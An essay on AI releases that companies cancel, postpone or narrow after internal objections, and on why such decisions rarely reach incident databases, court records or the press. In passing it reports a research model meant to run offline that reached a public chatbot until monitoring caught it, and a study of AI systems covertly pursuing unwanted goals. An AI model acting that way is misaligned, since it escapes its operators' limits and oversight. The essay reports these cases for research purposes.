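# Averted AI deployments: why they leave few records and how to study them

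## What counts as an averted deployment

In the summer of 2022 Anthropic, which then had roughly fifty employees, finished training its chatbot Claude. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, worried about the consequences of releasing it and decided to keep testing it internally instead. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which set off a surge of investment. Perrigo, who interviewed Amodei for *Inside Anthropic* (TIME, 2024), reports that Amodei wanted to avoid starting a race to build more dangerous systems. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, which would have looked like an ordinary product launch to anyone who had not heard of the earlier decision.

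An averted deployment is a planned release of an AI system that an organisation cancels, postpones or narrows before the system reaches its intended users. Organisations do this for many reasons, such as poor performance or high running costs. The cases most relevant to AI safety are those in which someone inside the organisation objected. An internal objection is a concern about harm that staff, a review body or advisers raise within the organisation planning the release. The objection is heeded if the organisation stops or changes the release because of it, and overruled if the organisation goes ahead as planned.

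A deployment counts as averted only if it was stopped because of an objection. A stop that follows an objection may have had another cause, so a researcher has to establish separately that the release did not happen as planned and that the objection was the reason. In the Claude case, Amodei both had the worry and had the power to decide, so the link between the worry and the decision is unusually direct, but the evidence for that link is largely his own word.

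### Four outcomes

The plainest outcome is cancellation, where the organisation gives up the release. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The Wall Street Journal first reported the decision, and Reuters relayed it in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

In a postponement, the organisation still intends to release the system, but at a later date. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run on their own machines. Silicon UK reported that this was the second delay in about a month, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted time to "review high-risk areas" and could not say how long that would take. He argued that nobody can recall the weights once they are released.

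A company can also release the system to fewer people or with fewer functions. On 30 September 2026 Google gave its Gemini 4 Argon model only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts because it feared misuse by hackers, according to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic similarly limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to a small number of trusted organisations, according to the same article.

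The remaining possibility is to keep the system for internal deployment, which is use inside the organisation that built it, whether or not it is ever released outside. Anthropic did this with the first Claude for its early months, and explained in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it had chosen to use the model for safety research rather than deploy it publicly. This is still deployment of a kind, because the company's staff and computers remain exposed to whatever risk prompted the concern, even though the public does not.

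Cases can move between these outcomes over time. Claude was an internal system in 2022, but by March 2023 it could be classed as a postponed one. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, but Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra launched on 17 November, fifty days after the news of the cancellation. This is a cancellation if the unit of study is the version, or a delay of about seven weeks if it is the product line. A workable rule is to count versions, record each outcome as it stood on the planned release date, and log later events in a separate field.

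Argon raises a different difficulty, because an organisation can only narrow a release if it had planned a wider one. Thirteen days after the restricted start, Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced access for developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* noted that people on Google's free tier were still waiting, and that Google had named in advance the customers who would come first in the wider rollout. Google may have planned a staged launch all along, in which case it averted nothing. An internal launch plan from before September would settle this, but without one, Argon is a doubtful example of an averted deployment.

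### Three kinds of trigger

Amodei's decision is an example of a stop that began with a person's objection. An identifiable person in a known role thought the release was a mistake and was able to act on that view or persuade someone who could.

In a formal review, a committee or safety team examines the system before release, and its verdict informs the decision. Altman's delay of a model in July 2025 comes close to this, but he postponed the model so that a review could take place, and the review had not yet reached a verdict.

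In a preset test, the organisation writes down beforehand what result will delay a system. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, sets such thresholds. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) describes the higher of the two for cybersecurity, called Critical. A model reaches it if, equipped with tools, it can find unknown software flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human involvement, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. The framework then calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. A model that reaches the threshold can still be released. GPT-6.1 Terra reached it, and in October 2026 OpenAI released the model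 with the protections it had built for an earlier one.

A failed test is best read as an objection made in advance, by the people who wrote the threshold, to any system that would cross it. This is debatable, since nobody has to speak up when the test fails. Researchers should therefore record whether a stop followed from a written rule or from a complaint. Applying a rule takes less courage from an individual engineer than complaining does, so the two kinds of stop are evidence of different things about the organisation.

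A single case can also involve more than one trigger. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes a statement in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar", and the press reports also mention concerns from researchers. It is not public whether OpenAI had set that bar before the tests began.

### Why the definition has to come first

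Amazon's recruiting tool is probably the best-known stopped AI project, but writers disagree about what kind of stop it was. In *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, Dastin (2018) reported that a team in Edinburgh had been building software since 2014 to score job applicants from one to five stars. The models learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and marked down any that contained the word "women's". Amazon noticed the problem in 2015 and edited the programs, but could not be sure they wouldn't discriminate in other ways. It had disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

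Accounts differ on whether the tool reached its intended users. Dastin's sources told him that recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* treats the tool as having been in use, whereas by Amazon's account it was cancelled before release. A researcher could also classify the case as a narrower internal deployment, because a much weaker version survived for chores such as removing duplicate candidate profiles. The reason the project ended is unclear too, since Dastin's sources also described results that were close to random and executives who had lost hope in it.

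Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, avoid the Amazon problem with a broader category. They define "non-development" as a decision not to build a proposed system, and "abandonment" as a decision to stop building or using one, at any time before or after deployment. This suits their question, which is what leads organisations to give up on AI systems. They sort the factors into six categories, which are ethical concerns, stakeholder feedback, development difficulties, organisational dynamics, limited resources and legal concerns. In the real cases they examined, the reasons were often not ethical, which is a useful warning to anyone who collects these cases. But "abandonment" is too broad for studying whether an objection kept a system from its users, because it groups systems that were never released with systems that people had used for years.

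Researchers who settle the definition after collecting the cases can reach almost any conclusion. If only cancellations count, two of the six cases in the table below remain, and one of those is Amazon. If every restricted launch counts, all six remain and the industry looks rather careful. Researchers therefore need to write down the definition before they start searching, along with a rule for cases where the facts are incomplete, such as Claude 3.5 Opus. Willison quotes a Bloomberg report in which an Anthropic spokesperson attributed the model's disappearance from the company's website to a marketing decision to show only available and benchmarked models. Amodei still planned to release it but would not commit to a timetable. That may have been a postponement, and nobody has reported an objection, so the case should be recorded as "possible averted deployment, no known objection".

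### Withdrawals and near misses

A withdrawal takes a system out of use after its release. In June 2026 the United States government briefly forced Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Mythos and Claude Fable models that it had already released to the public, according to an Arab News article on Argon. Customers had been using those models and could see that they were gone, whereas an averted deployment has no such witnesses outside the organisation. The suspension also falls outside the subject because the pressure came from a government and not from within the company.

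A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, through luck or because someone intervened. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes one from September 2026, in which a research model that was supposed to work offline during training reached a public chatbot, a monitoring system raised an alert, and OpenAI stopped the run. That event happened at a specific time and someone can look it up in a log, whereas an averted deployment may involve only a decision. The two can be connected, for instance when staff cite a near miss as their reason for opposing a release, but a careful count would list them separately.

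### Why the visible cases mislead

Much of what outsiders know about AI going wrong comes from incident databases, which are public catalogues of harms and near-harms involving AI. Editors compile them mostly from news reports. A release that never took place injures nobody and gives reporters little to write about, so it seldom gets an entry. Averted deployments are likely to have a low capture rate, meaning that only a small share of them ends up in the public record.

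This produces survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions from only the cases that passed a filter. For example, someone who judges a proofreader by the printed book sees only the misprints the proofreader missed, because the corrected ones leave no trace in it. An excellent proofreader with a sloppy author can therefore easily look worse than a poor one with a careful author.

Incident databases give a skewed picture of an organisation's safety culture, the shared habits that determine whether people raise concerns and whether those concerns change decisions. The databases mostly record systems that were deployed. In some of these cases someone objected and was overruled, and in others nobody objected. Cases where an objection stopped a deployment are largely missing, although they would count in the organisation's favour.

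### Six known cases

The table gives the lag between each stop and its disclosure, as far as the dates allow.

| What the company stopped | When | When the public learned of it, and the lag | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's recruiting tool: cancelled, borderline | By the start of 2017 | 10 October 2018; about 21 months or more | Dastin's story for the news agency Reuters, from five unnamed people |
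| Anthropic's first Claude: kept for internal deployment, later released | Summer 2022 | 8 March 2023; about 6 to 9 months | A sentence in an essay by Anthropic; later, interviews with Amodei |
| OpenAI's open-weight model: postponed | July 2025 | July 2025, in the week of the planned release; probably days, a month at most | Altman, on social media |
| Claude Mythos Preview: narrowed | 2026, day unknown | By 30 September 2026; lag unknown | Press coverage, including Arab News |
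| GPT-6.1 Astra: cancelled | By 28 September 2026, day unknown | 28 September 2026; lag unknown | Wall Street Journal report, and a statement from OpenAI the same day |
| Gemini 4 Argon: narrowed, doubtful | 30 September 2026, the start of the restricted release | The same day; no lag | Google's own announcement |

Several of these figures are uncertain. Anthropic says the first Claude was trained in the spring of 2022, while Perrigo says training finished in the summer. If the decision came in the spring, the lag would be nearly a year. The upper limit for the open-weight model is based on the earlier delay, about a month before, when OpenAI set a new date. OpenAI cannot have decided to miss that date before setting it. For Argon, the lag is measured from the day the restriction took effect because the day Google decided on it is unknown.

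The cases have little in common. One came out through unnamed insiders long after the project ended, another through half a paragraph in an essay on research strategy, and others through the company's own announcement. The systems range from a hiring tool built by a team of about a dozen to some of the most capable models in the world. The shorter lags further down the table don't show that companies have become more open, because recent cases with long lags have yet to surface. A stop from September 2026 that was public by that November cannot have a lag of more than about two months, whereas one from 2017 has had years to surface. If a company quietly dropped a system in 2026 and an employee first mentions it in 2029, that case will have a long lag, but no table can include it yet.

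The first Claude shows the work such a case requires. A researcher has to find it, which in early 2023 meant noticing one sentence in a long essay, and then identify the reason the organisation gave in public for stopping the release. Anthropic wrote in 2023 of putting safety research first, while Amodei, in a podcast interview that NDTV reported in February 2026, spoke of the pressure an early release would have put on other companies to race. The researcher then has to test whether the stated concern caused the stop, and judge whether the stop did any good, given that the race began within months anyway. Finally, the researcher has to correct for companies that made a similar choice and never mentioned it.

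## How few stopped systems appear in public records

Nobody has counted averted deployments directly. The closest measurement covers the wider category of abandoned AI projects. Chappidi and Singh looked for such projects in a public database of AI incidents, then asked people who build AI systems about their own. The database and the builders' answers differ on when and why organisations stop, and the differences give some idea of what the public record lacks.

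### Abandoned systems in one database

The database was the AIAAIC Repository, a crowdsourced catalogue of "AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies", which held 2,109 entries in October 2025. One of its fields describes how the responsible organisation reacted, for example with an apology, a policy review or a suspension. Chappidi and Singh searched that field for thirteen words such as "scrapped", "halted" and "cancellation", and found 143 entries. After reading the entries and their press coverage, they discarded 52, either because no AI system was involved or because the organisation had only changed the system or later brought it back. That left 91 cases from 2016 to 2025, a little over 4% of the repository.

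In 77 of the 91 cases, the organisation had already deployed the system. About 5% of the cases (roughly five) ended at the proposal stage, and another 5% ended during a pilot. If the 14 cases outside the 77 were all stopped before deployment, they make up about 0.7% of the repository. Not all of the 14 are averted deployments, since a proposal can also be dropped because the money ran out or outsiders protested.

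The search method probably also missed cases in which a company quietly dropped a product without an incident, because it relied on a field for reactions to incidents. Chappidi and Singh excluded systems that were changed rather than abandoned. They left out HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, because it removed facial analysis from its algorithm and kept the rest. This rule makes sense in a study of abandonment, but it would exclude many releases that a company narrowed or postponed, which count as averted deployments.

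### What practitioners reported

Chappidi and Singh recruited survey respondents through LinkedIn, Slack, mailing lists and workshops. They received 36 complete responses and removed 8 from people who had no part in designing, building or running AI systems. The remaining 28 practitioners described 12 projects that their organisations abandoned, 5 that continued although the respondent thought they should have stopped, and 23 that the respondent considered justified.

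Nine of the 12 abandoned projects ended while the team was still defining the problem, collecting data or evaluating the model. Two more ended during retraining, which could have happened before or after release, and one ended at deployment. Even if both systems being retrained were already in use, the survey has three early stops for every later one, whereas the database has five or six later stops for every early one.

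The reasons differ just as much. A case can have several reasons, so the columns below add up to more than the number of cases. Some cells have two numbers because the counts in the paper's text and summary table do not always agree. The first number is from the text and the second is from the table.

| Reason for abandonment | Database cases (of 91) | Survey cases (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
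| Stakeholder feedback | 48 or 45 | 8 |
| Legal or regulatory concerns | 38 or 37 | 1 |
| Development difficulties | 26 or 23 | 14 |
| Organisational dynamics | 3 or 10 | 9 |
| Limited resources | 4 | 9 |

Ethical concerns appear in 89% of the database cases and in three of the 17 survey cases (18%). Five of the 17 survey projects continued, so the 18% partly reflects reasons that didn't stop a project. All three ethical cases are among the 12 abandoned projects, where they make up 25%, still far below the database's 89%.

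Most of the remaining gap probably comes from how the cases were selected. People submit entries to the AIAAIC Repository because a system looks harmful or controversial, so an ethical concern is almost a requirement for inclusion. Coders also have to rely on the reasons reported in the press, which can differ from those the organisation gives, as happened with Stanford's Alpaca language model. The survey has the opposite problem. Its participants volunteered, and many of the projects were routine tools, such as one that summarised notifications for software engineers, which are less likely to raise ethical objections. Neither source is a representative sample of all stopped systems, and 12 projects are too few for a precise estimate.

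Internal objections are also hard to find in these figures because they have no category of their own. If an employee argued that a hiring model discriminated against women, a coder could file the case under ethical concerns, stakeholder feedback (which includes employee resistance) or both. A manager's loss of enthusiasm would go under organisational dynamics, the category where the two database counts differ most. According to the text, 23 of the 26 cases of development difficulties involved poor performance, which may explain why the two counts for that category differ. The other differences have no obvious explanation.

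The survey project that most resembled an averted deployment was a model for identifying high-risk labour operations. The respondent reported worries about discrimination, privacy and loss of human control, and said that stakeholders had advised against building it. But the team also had no way to measure what the model was supposed to predict, so the objections may have made no difference. In one of the five projects that continued, the respondent had warned a client about hallucinations (false statements that a language model presents as fact), but the client wanted an AI product anyway. This looks rather like an overruled objection, although the respondent listed no ethical concern.

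### A process that begins with outsiders

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024), the main earlier study, followed public campaigns against algorithms. Johnson and colleagues reviewed every incident posted in three databases before January 2024, and added cases from research papers, web searches and conversations with experts. From these they selected 40 systems that critics had wanted to stop. Organisations had abandoned 24, and the other 16 were still in use. Johnson and colleagues wanted a range of domains and enough sources to build a timeline, and within a domain they chose cases by the amount of public documentation. This is sensible for studying how campaigns unfold, but 24 out of 40 is not an estimate of how often organisations abandon systems, and poorly documented stops had little chance of selection.

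They found that the campaigns tended to pass through six phases:

1. **Discovery:** the public learns that the system exists, or that it does harm.
2. **Diagnosis:** critics gather evidence, for instance by testing the system or requesting official records.
3. **Dissemination:** critics bring their findings to a wider audience.
4. **Dialogue:** the organisation answers its critics, or refuses to.
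5. **Decision:** the organisation, a court or a legislature decides whether to keep, repair or abandon the system.
6. **Death:** the organisation winds the system down, and people it harmed may seek redress.

In May 2023 an activist posted screenshots of Tessa, a chatbot run by an American eating-disorder charity, giving advice that could trigger an eating disorder, such as counting calories. The post went viral, and a vice-president of the charity accused the activist of lying. Two days later the charity announced that it would shut Tessa down.

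In an internal stop, by contrast, the staff know from the start that the system exists, and they can test it without filing a records request. An engineer who finds a problem takes it to a manager or a review board, and the argument that follows is private. If the system is never released, there are no past users to compensate. Only the decision phase is much the same. Public discovery can also come after the stop, as with Amazon's recruiting tool, one of the 40 cases, which the public discovered only after the project had ended.

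Johnson and colleagues would reply that the phases can repeat, change order or be absent, and also apply to systems nobody has deployed. One of their examples is an algorithm that Missouri planned to use to decide who qualified for home care. The state published the plan and invited comments, and outside researchers found that it would severely cut care for a large group of residents. The phases fit this case, but only because Missouri announced its plan in advance. Outsiders can't discover problems with a plan that an organisation keeps private.

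One case on the list is closer to an internal stop. A New Zealand minister halted a model for predicting which children were at risk, after concerns arose while the project was seeking ethics approval for further study. The objection counts as internal only if the reviewers were advising the government rather than criticising it from outside, which is unclear from the short case description.

### Whether a cancelled release could enter a database

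A stopped system can be missing from a database because nobody reported it or because the database's rules exclude it. The three main databases have considerably different rules about including stopped systems.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) covers alleged harms and near-harms to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) note in *From Incidents to Insights* that its editors do not define harm strictly, and that contributors need only a "plausible argument" that harm occurred. An entry still requires an event. An editor could reasonably accept the near miss with OpenAI's offline research model as a near-harm, but the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra would have trouble qualifying by itself because it is a decision.

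AIID entries come from volunteers, who mostly submit news articles they happen to have read. By the middle of 2026, 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*). Since 2023 the editors have also tagged public responses from developers and deployers, which could add an inside view, but Richards and colleagues report that only 5.8% of new incidents have one. If companies seldom explain incidents that are already public, they are unlikely to submit entries about systems unknown to outsiders.

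The AIAAIC Repository's criteria admit cancelled releases more easily because they also cover risks and controversies. Chappidi and Singh found proposal-stage cases there, so a system can be listed before anyone has used it. However, someone outside the organization still has to know about the plan and care enough to submit it.

The third database is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It separates incidents, in which an AI system led to harm, from hazards, in which the development, use or malfunction of a system could plausibly lead to harm. Because the definition of a hazard includes development, a system that was never released can count as one. When Mengesha and colleagues counted, the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. A model that a company held back because of its hacking abilities would seem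 to qualify as a hazard, though one could argue that holding it back removed the hazard.

The monitor collects its entries automatically. A news platform supplies clusters of articles about the same event, and language models sort these into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. The software processes articles in a rolling four-day window, so reports that appear further apart may become separate entries. This works better for a car crash than for a stopped release, because the first report of a stopped release and the explanation can be years apart. Even if the monitor picked up Anthropic's essay about the first Claude and the later interviews with Amodei, it could easily record them as unrelated events.

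| Database | What it covers | Where entries come from | Could a cancelled release enter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Alleged harms and near-harms | Volunteers' submissions, mostly news articles, which editors review | Probably only if a harm or near miss came with it |
| AIAAIC | Risks, harms, incidents and controversies | Public submissions drawing on public reports | Yes, if it became a public controversy |
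| OECD monitor | Incidents, and hazards that could lead to them | News articles, which software sorts | Yes, as a hazard, if the press covered it |

In practice all three depend heavily on the press. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, argue that news-based databases favour incidents that are novel or emotive, have a human story or involve measurable harm such as a death. Reports can also take weeks or months to reach a database. To avoid these problems, they collected conversations with AI systems that users had posted on X, and found 698 incidents of systems covertly pursuing unwanted goals or behaving in related ways. This works well for systems in use, but users have no conversations to post from a system that never reached them.

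### From a thousand stops to six entries

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a case must pass to enter a database. The harm has to occur and be detectable, and someone has to recognise it as an AI failure. A record then has to exist and survive, and it has to reach someone who reports it. A database has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit the database's scope. They add that the biases at these filters multiply, so a kind of case that is slightly less likely to pass each one is much less likely to pass them all.

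An averted deployment fails at the first filter because no harm occurred. The funnel can be used for such cases if it starts from the objection instead of the harm. Detection then means that someone inside the organization noticed the danger, which is true of every averted deployment by definition. Attribution means that the people involved see the stop as a result of the objection rather than as an ordinary delay or a change of product strategy. The other filters stay the same.

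The table below follows 1,000 harmful releases and 1,000 averted deployments through the funnel. All the pass rates are invented, since nobody has measured them. Each rate is the share of cases reaching a filter that pass it.

| Filter | Harmful releases: pass rate | Cases left | Averted deployments: pass rate | Cases left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 80% | 800 | 100% | 1,000 |
| Attribution | 75% | 600 | 50% | 500 |
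| Recording | 80% | 480 | 60% | 300 |
| Disclosure and reporting | 50% | 240 | 10% | 30 |
| Pick-up by a database | 50% | 120 | 50% | 15 |
| Scope | 90% | 108 | 40% | 6 |

The capture rate is the product of the six pass rates. For averted deployments it is 1 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.006, or 0.6%, compared with 10.8% for harmful releases. Four of the six filters let through at least half of the averted deployments that reach them, but only 6 of the 1,000 enter the database. The database would contain 18 harmful releases for every averted deployment, although the two were equally common.

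Because the pass rates multiply, doubling any one of them, such as the share of recorded stops that organisations disclose, would only double the database from 6 entries to 12. If organisations disclosed all their recorded stops, it would have 60 entries, and 940 cases would still be missing. If any rate is zero, no cases reach the database, whatever the other rates are. The AIID's scope rule may bring a rate close to zero for releases that a company cancelled without a near miss.

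The average also hides large differences between organisations. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 stops happen at famous AI companies, where reporters have sources and any cancelled model is news, and that 5% of these reach the database. If about 0.1% of the other 900 do, the database again has six entries, five of them from the famous companies. Five of the six known cases described earlier also came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. This match doesn't confirm the invented rates, but it shows how a short list of frontier models could come from a much larger population of ordinary hospital tools, chatbots and hiring software.

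The 14 early stops in the AIAAIC Repository are of little use for estimating how many stops there really are without the capture rate. If all 14 were averted deployments, the true number would be about 2,300 at a capture rate of 0.6% and about 230 at a rate of 6%.

Epidemiologists sometimes estimate the total number of cases by comparing two independent lists. If one list has 20 cases, the other has 15 and 5 are on both, then the first list includes a third of the cases on the second. If it includes the same share of all cases, there are about 60 in total. Researchers cannot yet do this for averted deployments. The practitioners in the survey were anonymous, so nobody can reliably match their 12 projects to the 91 in the repository. Comparing the AIID with the OECD monitor would not work well either, because both draw on much of the same news. They would share too many cases, and the estimate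 would be too low.

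## Why decisions to stop are seldom recorded or disclosed

In the funnel, which used invented rates, organisations recorded 60% of the stops they recognised, and outsiders learned of 10% of those. There is some evidence about why the real rates are low. Suppose a company that sells hospital software plans to release a triage tool in March. At a February meeting, a nurse on its advisory panel says that the tool underrates chest pain in women, and the product manager agrees to hold it back. A researcher can learn of this five years later only if someone wrote down the reason, the company kept the document, and a person who has seen it is free to talk.

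### Decisions that nobody writes down

The manager might just change a date in the project plan. The plan then shows a delay but nothing about the nurse, and a colleague who reads it a year later could easily assume that an engineering problem caused the delay.

The closest research on this is about thirty years old and concerns information systems, the software companies commission to handle orders, accounts or bookings. *Learning from Abandoned Information Systems Development Projects* (Ewusi-Mensah and Przasnyski, 1995) reports a survey of companies about post-mortems, their reviews of why a project failed. The data suggested that most organisations kept no records of their failed projects and made no formal effort to understand what had gone wrong. Yet cancellations were common at the time. *Critical Issues in Abandoned Information Systems Development Projects* (Ewusi-Mensah, 1997) cites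 an estimate by the Standish Group, a research firm, that companies cancelled 31% of new projects before completion.

Ewusi-Mensah traces part of the problem to how companies treated staff when they cancelled a project. They often fired or demoted people, and those who kept their jobs learned to say little, which he calls a "code of silence". One of his examples is Confirm, a reservation system that two hotel chains, a car-rental company and a subsidiary of American Airlines began in 1988 and cancelled in 1992, after spending $125 million. The chief executive of the airline's parent company wrote to the other partners that the project's managers were inept and had apparently hidden technical problems on purpose. After such a letter, few people would volunteer an account of their own part in the project.

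Even willing sources become less useful over time, because they forget details or leave the company and become hard to find. Ewusi-Mensah therefore advises executives to begin a review as soon as they decide to cancel, before telling the team. A respected senior executive or an outside consultant should lead it, and participants should be promised that nobody will suffer for what they say.

This research may not fully apply to AI, for two reasons. First, teams now leave far more records by accident, such as emails, chat messages, test results and old versions of code, so a project without a post-mortem may still have left thousands of files. These files often show that work stopped but not why. Second, the projects in the 1990s studies were mostly failures of management or engineering, and people had blame to avoid. A manager who stopped a dangerous product might be proud of it and want the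 reason on file. But that file would also show that the company knew about a danger, which could hurt it in court if it later released something similar. A company that expects lawsuits would probably give more weight to the legal risk.

The records a decision to stop leaves also depend on what prompted it. If a model fails a preset test, there is a written threshold, a result to compare with it, and usually a document reporting the failure, but an objection raised at a meeting may leave no record. A researcher who works from internal documents will therefore tend to find stops that followed from rules and miss those that depended on one person speaking up.

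### Deleted messages

Perhaps the manager did pass on the nurse's objection to an engineer in the company's chat system. Companies routinely delete such messages after a set period, and this is usually legal. In the United States, a company has to start preserving evidence when it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. Its lawyers then instruct staff to keep everything relevant, which is called a litigation hold. A company that held a product back before it hurt anyone may have no reason to expect a lawsuit, in which case it keeps deleting messages on its usual schedule.

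Google's antitrust cases show that messages can disappear even under a legal hold. The cases concerned app stores, search and advertising, not the release of an AI system, but they are among the best-documented examples of a technology company's internal discussions going missing. The firmest finding came from Judge James Donato in the app-store litigation. Edelman's *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful* quotes him on Google's "intentional failure" to preserve its chats. Donato gave the jury a permissive adverse-inference instruction, which allowed but did not require jurors to assume that the lost messages would have been bad for Google.

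Two other judges criticised Google without penalising it. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, who found that Google was an illegal monopolist in search, wrote that he was taken aback by "the lengths to which Google goes to avoid creating a paper trail". He declined to impose sanctions because he could decide the case without making assumptions about the deleted chats, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge who ruled against Google is 'taken aback' by its efforts*. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google's disregard for the rules on evidence and its misuse of legal privilege "may well be sanctionable". Bloomberg Government's *Google Illegally Monopolized Ad Tech Markets, Judge Says* reports that she also saw no need for sanctions, since the government had won on the evidence available.

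In May 2025, plaintiffs in another advertising case asked for permission to seek an adverse inference against Google. They alleged that Google had encouraged employees under a litigation hold to use auto-deleting chats, and that it had a policy of labelling sensitive information "privileged and confidential" to keep it out of court.

Judges Mehta and Brinkema could decide the Google antitrust cases without the deleted chats because they had millions of pages of other documents and testimony from many witnesses. A researcher studying a cancelled hospital AI tool has neither, so one deleted conversation may have been the only record of the decision.

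### Legal privilege

A document can also survive but be unavailable. Attorney-client privilege lets a client refuse to hand over confidential communications with a lawyer made to obtain legal advice. The privilege belongs to the client, who can give it up. It covers the communication but not the facts discussed in it, so a test result doesn't become privileged just because someone emailed it to a lawyer.

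The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, an October 2025 ruling against Meta, explains that attorney-client privilege exists so that people will speak freely and admit bad plans to a lawyer, who can then talk them out of those plans. The order repeats a remark credited to the American statesman Elihu Root, that about half of a decent lawyer's work is "telling would-be clients that they are damned fools and should stop".

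A lawyer who advises a company not to release a chatbot because it could hurt people is making an internal objection. If the company follows the advice, the best evidence of why the release stopped is a privileged document. The lawyer and the client know the reason, but the lawyer has to keep it confidential and the client has little reason to waive the privilege.

Meta's disputes over research on young users show how much lawyers can also influence what researchers write down. The broadest claims come from six whistleblowers from the company, who told Congress and two federal agencies in September 2025 that Meta had deleted or doctored research showing that children encountered grooming, sexual harassment and violence in its virtual-reality products. *Multiple company whistleblowers expose Meta for repeatedly covering up dangers to kids* (2025) gives their side of the case and was published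 by Whistleblower Aid, which represents them. The Star's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025) reports Senate testimony that lawyers screened, edited and sometimes vetoed sensitive studies. A letter to Meta from U.S. senators describes a "Social Issues Protocol" that required additional review of research on subjects such as suicide and eating disorders. Meta rejected the allegations as "stitched together", according to Crouse's *Did Meta Cover Up Child Safety Risks in VR?* (2025).

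The court's finding was narrower and concerned different documents. The District of Columbia was suing Meta over harm to teenagers and wanted to use four internal documents from November 2022 to July 2023, in which Meta researchers described what lawyers had told them. Judge Yvonne Williams read them in private. In two, researchers passed on lawyers' advice to remove findings that showed Meta knew about teenagers' developmental vulnerability, because government investigators could use those findings. The third was about lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenage mental health, and the fourth was about a presentation researchers had planned to give to executives.

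Williams assumed that the documents were privileged. She rejected the District's argument that Meta had given up the privilege by talking publicly about its research, but she agreed that the crime-fraud exception applied. This exception removes the privilege from communications that further a crime, a fraud or comparable misconduct. The District needed only to show probable cause, a far lower standard than proof at trial, and Williams wrote in a footnote that she had not decided whether Meta actually committed any misconduct. The ruling does support the claim that Meta's lawyers gave the advice, since Williams quoted their wording and Meta did not dispute what the documents said. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

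Federal judges handling related lawsuits in California have been less willing to apply the exception. *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (Field, 2026) reported in January that one judge had refused to apply it to certain documents about research on young users. In May, Magistrate Judge Peter Kang held that an employee's messages with in-house lawyers who wanted changes to a slide deck were privileged, but ordered Meta to produce more versions of the deck, according to *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (Daily Journal, 2026). This distinction is useful to researchers because successive drafts can show what someone removed even when the advice to remove it stays secret.

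Williams's order has survived so far, as the District's highest court declined in July 2026 to make her withdraw it (Varona, 2026, *Meta Can't Keep Certain Docs Secret In DC Social Media Row*). Meta had to show a "clear and indisputable" right to that relief, which is a high standard, so the decision does not fully endorse her reasoning. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business association that filed a brief supporting Meta, regards her ruling as expanding the crime-fraud exception.

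Two later episodes suggest that companies may also claim more privilege than they are entitled to. *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that a federal judge ordered Meta to re-examine its privilege claims for 300 documents. The plaintiffs' lawyers had complained of a "culture of privilege abuse" and pointed to Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", the usual abbreviation for attorney-client privilege in lists of withheld documents. *Meta To Rereview MDL Privilege Claims Under Special Master* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Meta agreed a month later to let an independent reviewer re-examine potentially thousands more. It is not yet known how many of those claims will fail.

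The crime-fraud exception won't help researchers much in studying averted deployments, because it applies only to legal advice that furthered misconduct. Attorney-client privilege is meant to protect advice that prevented a harmful release, so that advice will normally stay secret permanently.

### People who are not free to talk

If the documents are gone or privileged, a researcher can still ask the nurse, but she has probably signed a non-disclosure agreement, which forbids her to reveal the company's confidential information. An unreleased product almost certainly counts as confidential. Some employees also sign a non-disparagement agreement, promising not to criticise the company even if the criticism is true or reveals nothing confidential.

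In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit papers forbade departing staff to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or to mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, the share in the company they had already earned, which for many was worth more than everything else they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had worked on governance, left without signing although he expected to lose his equity.

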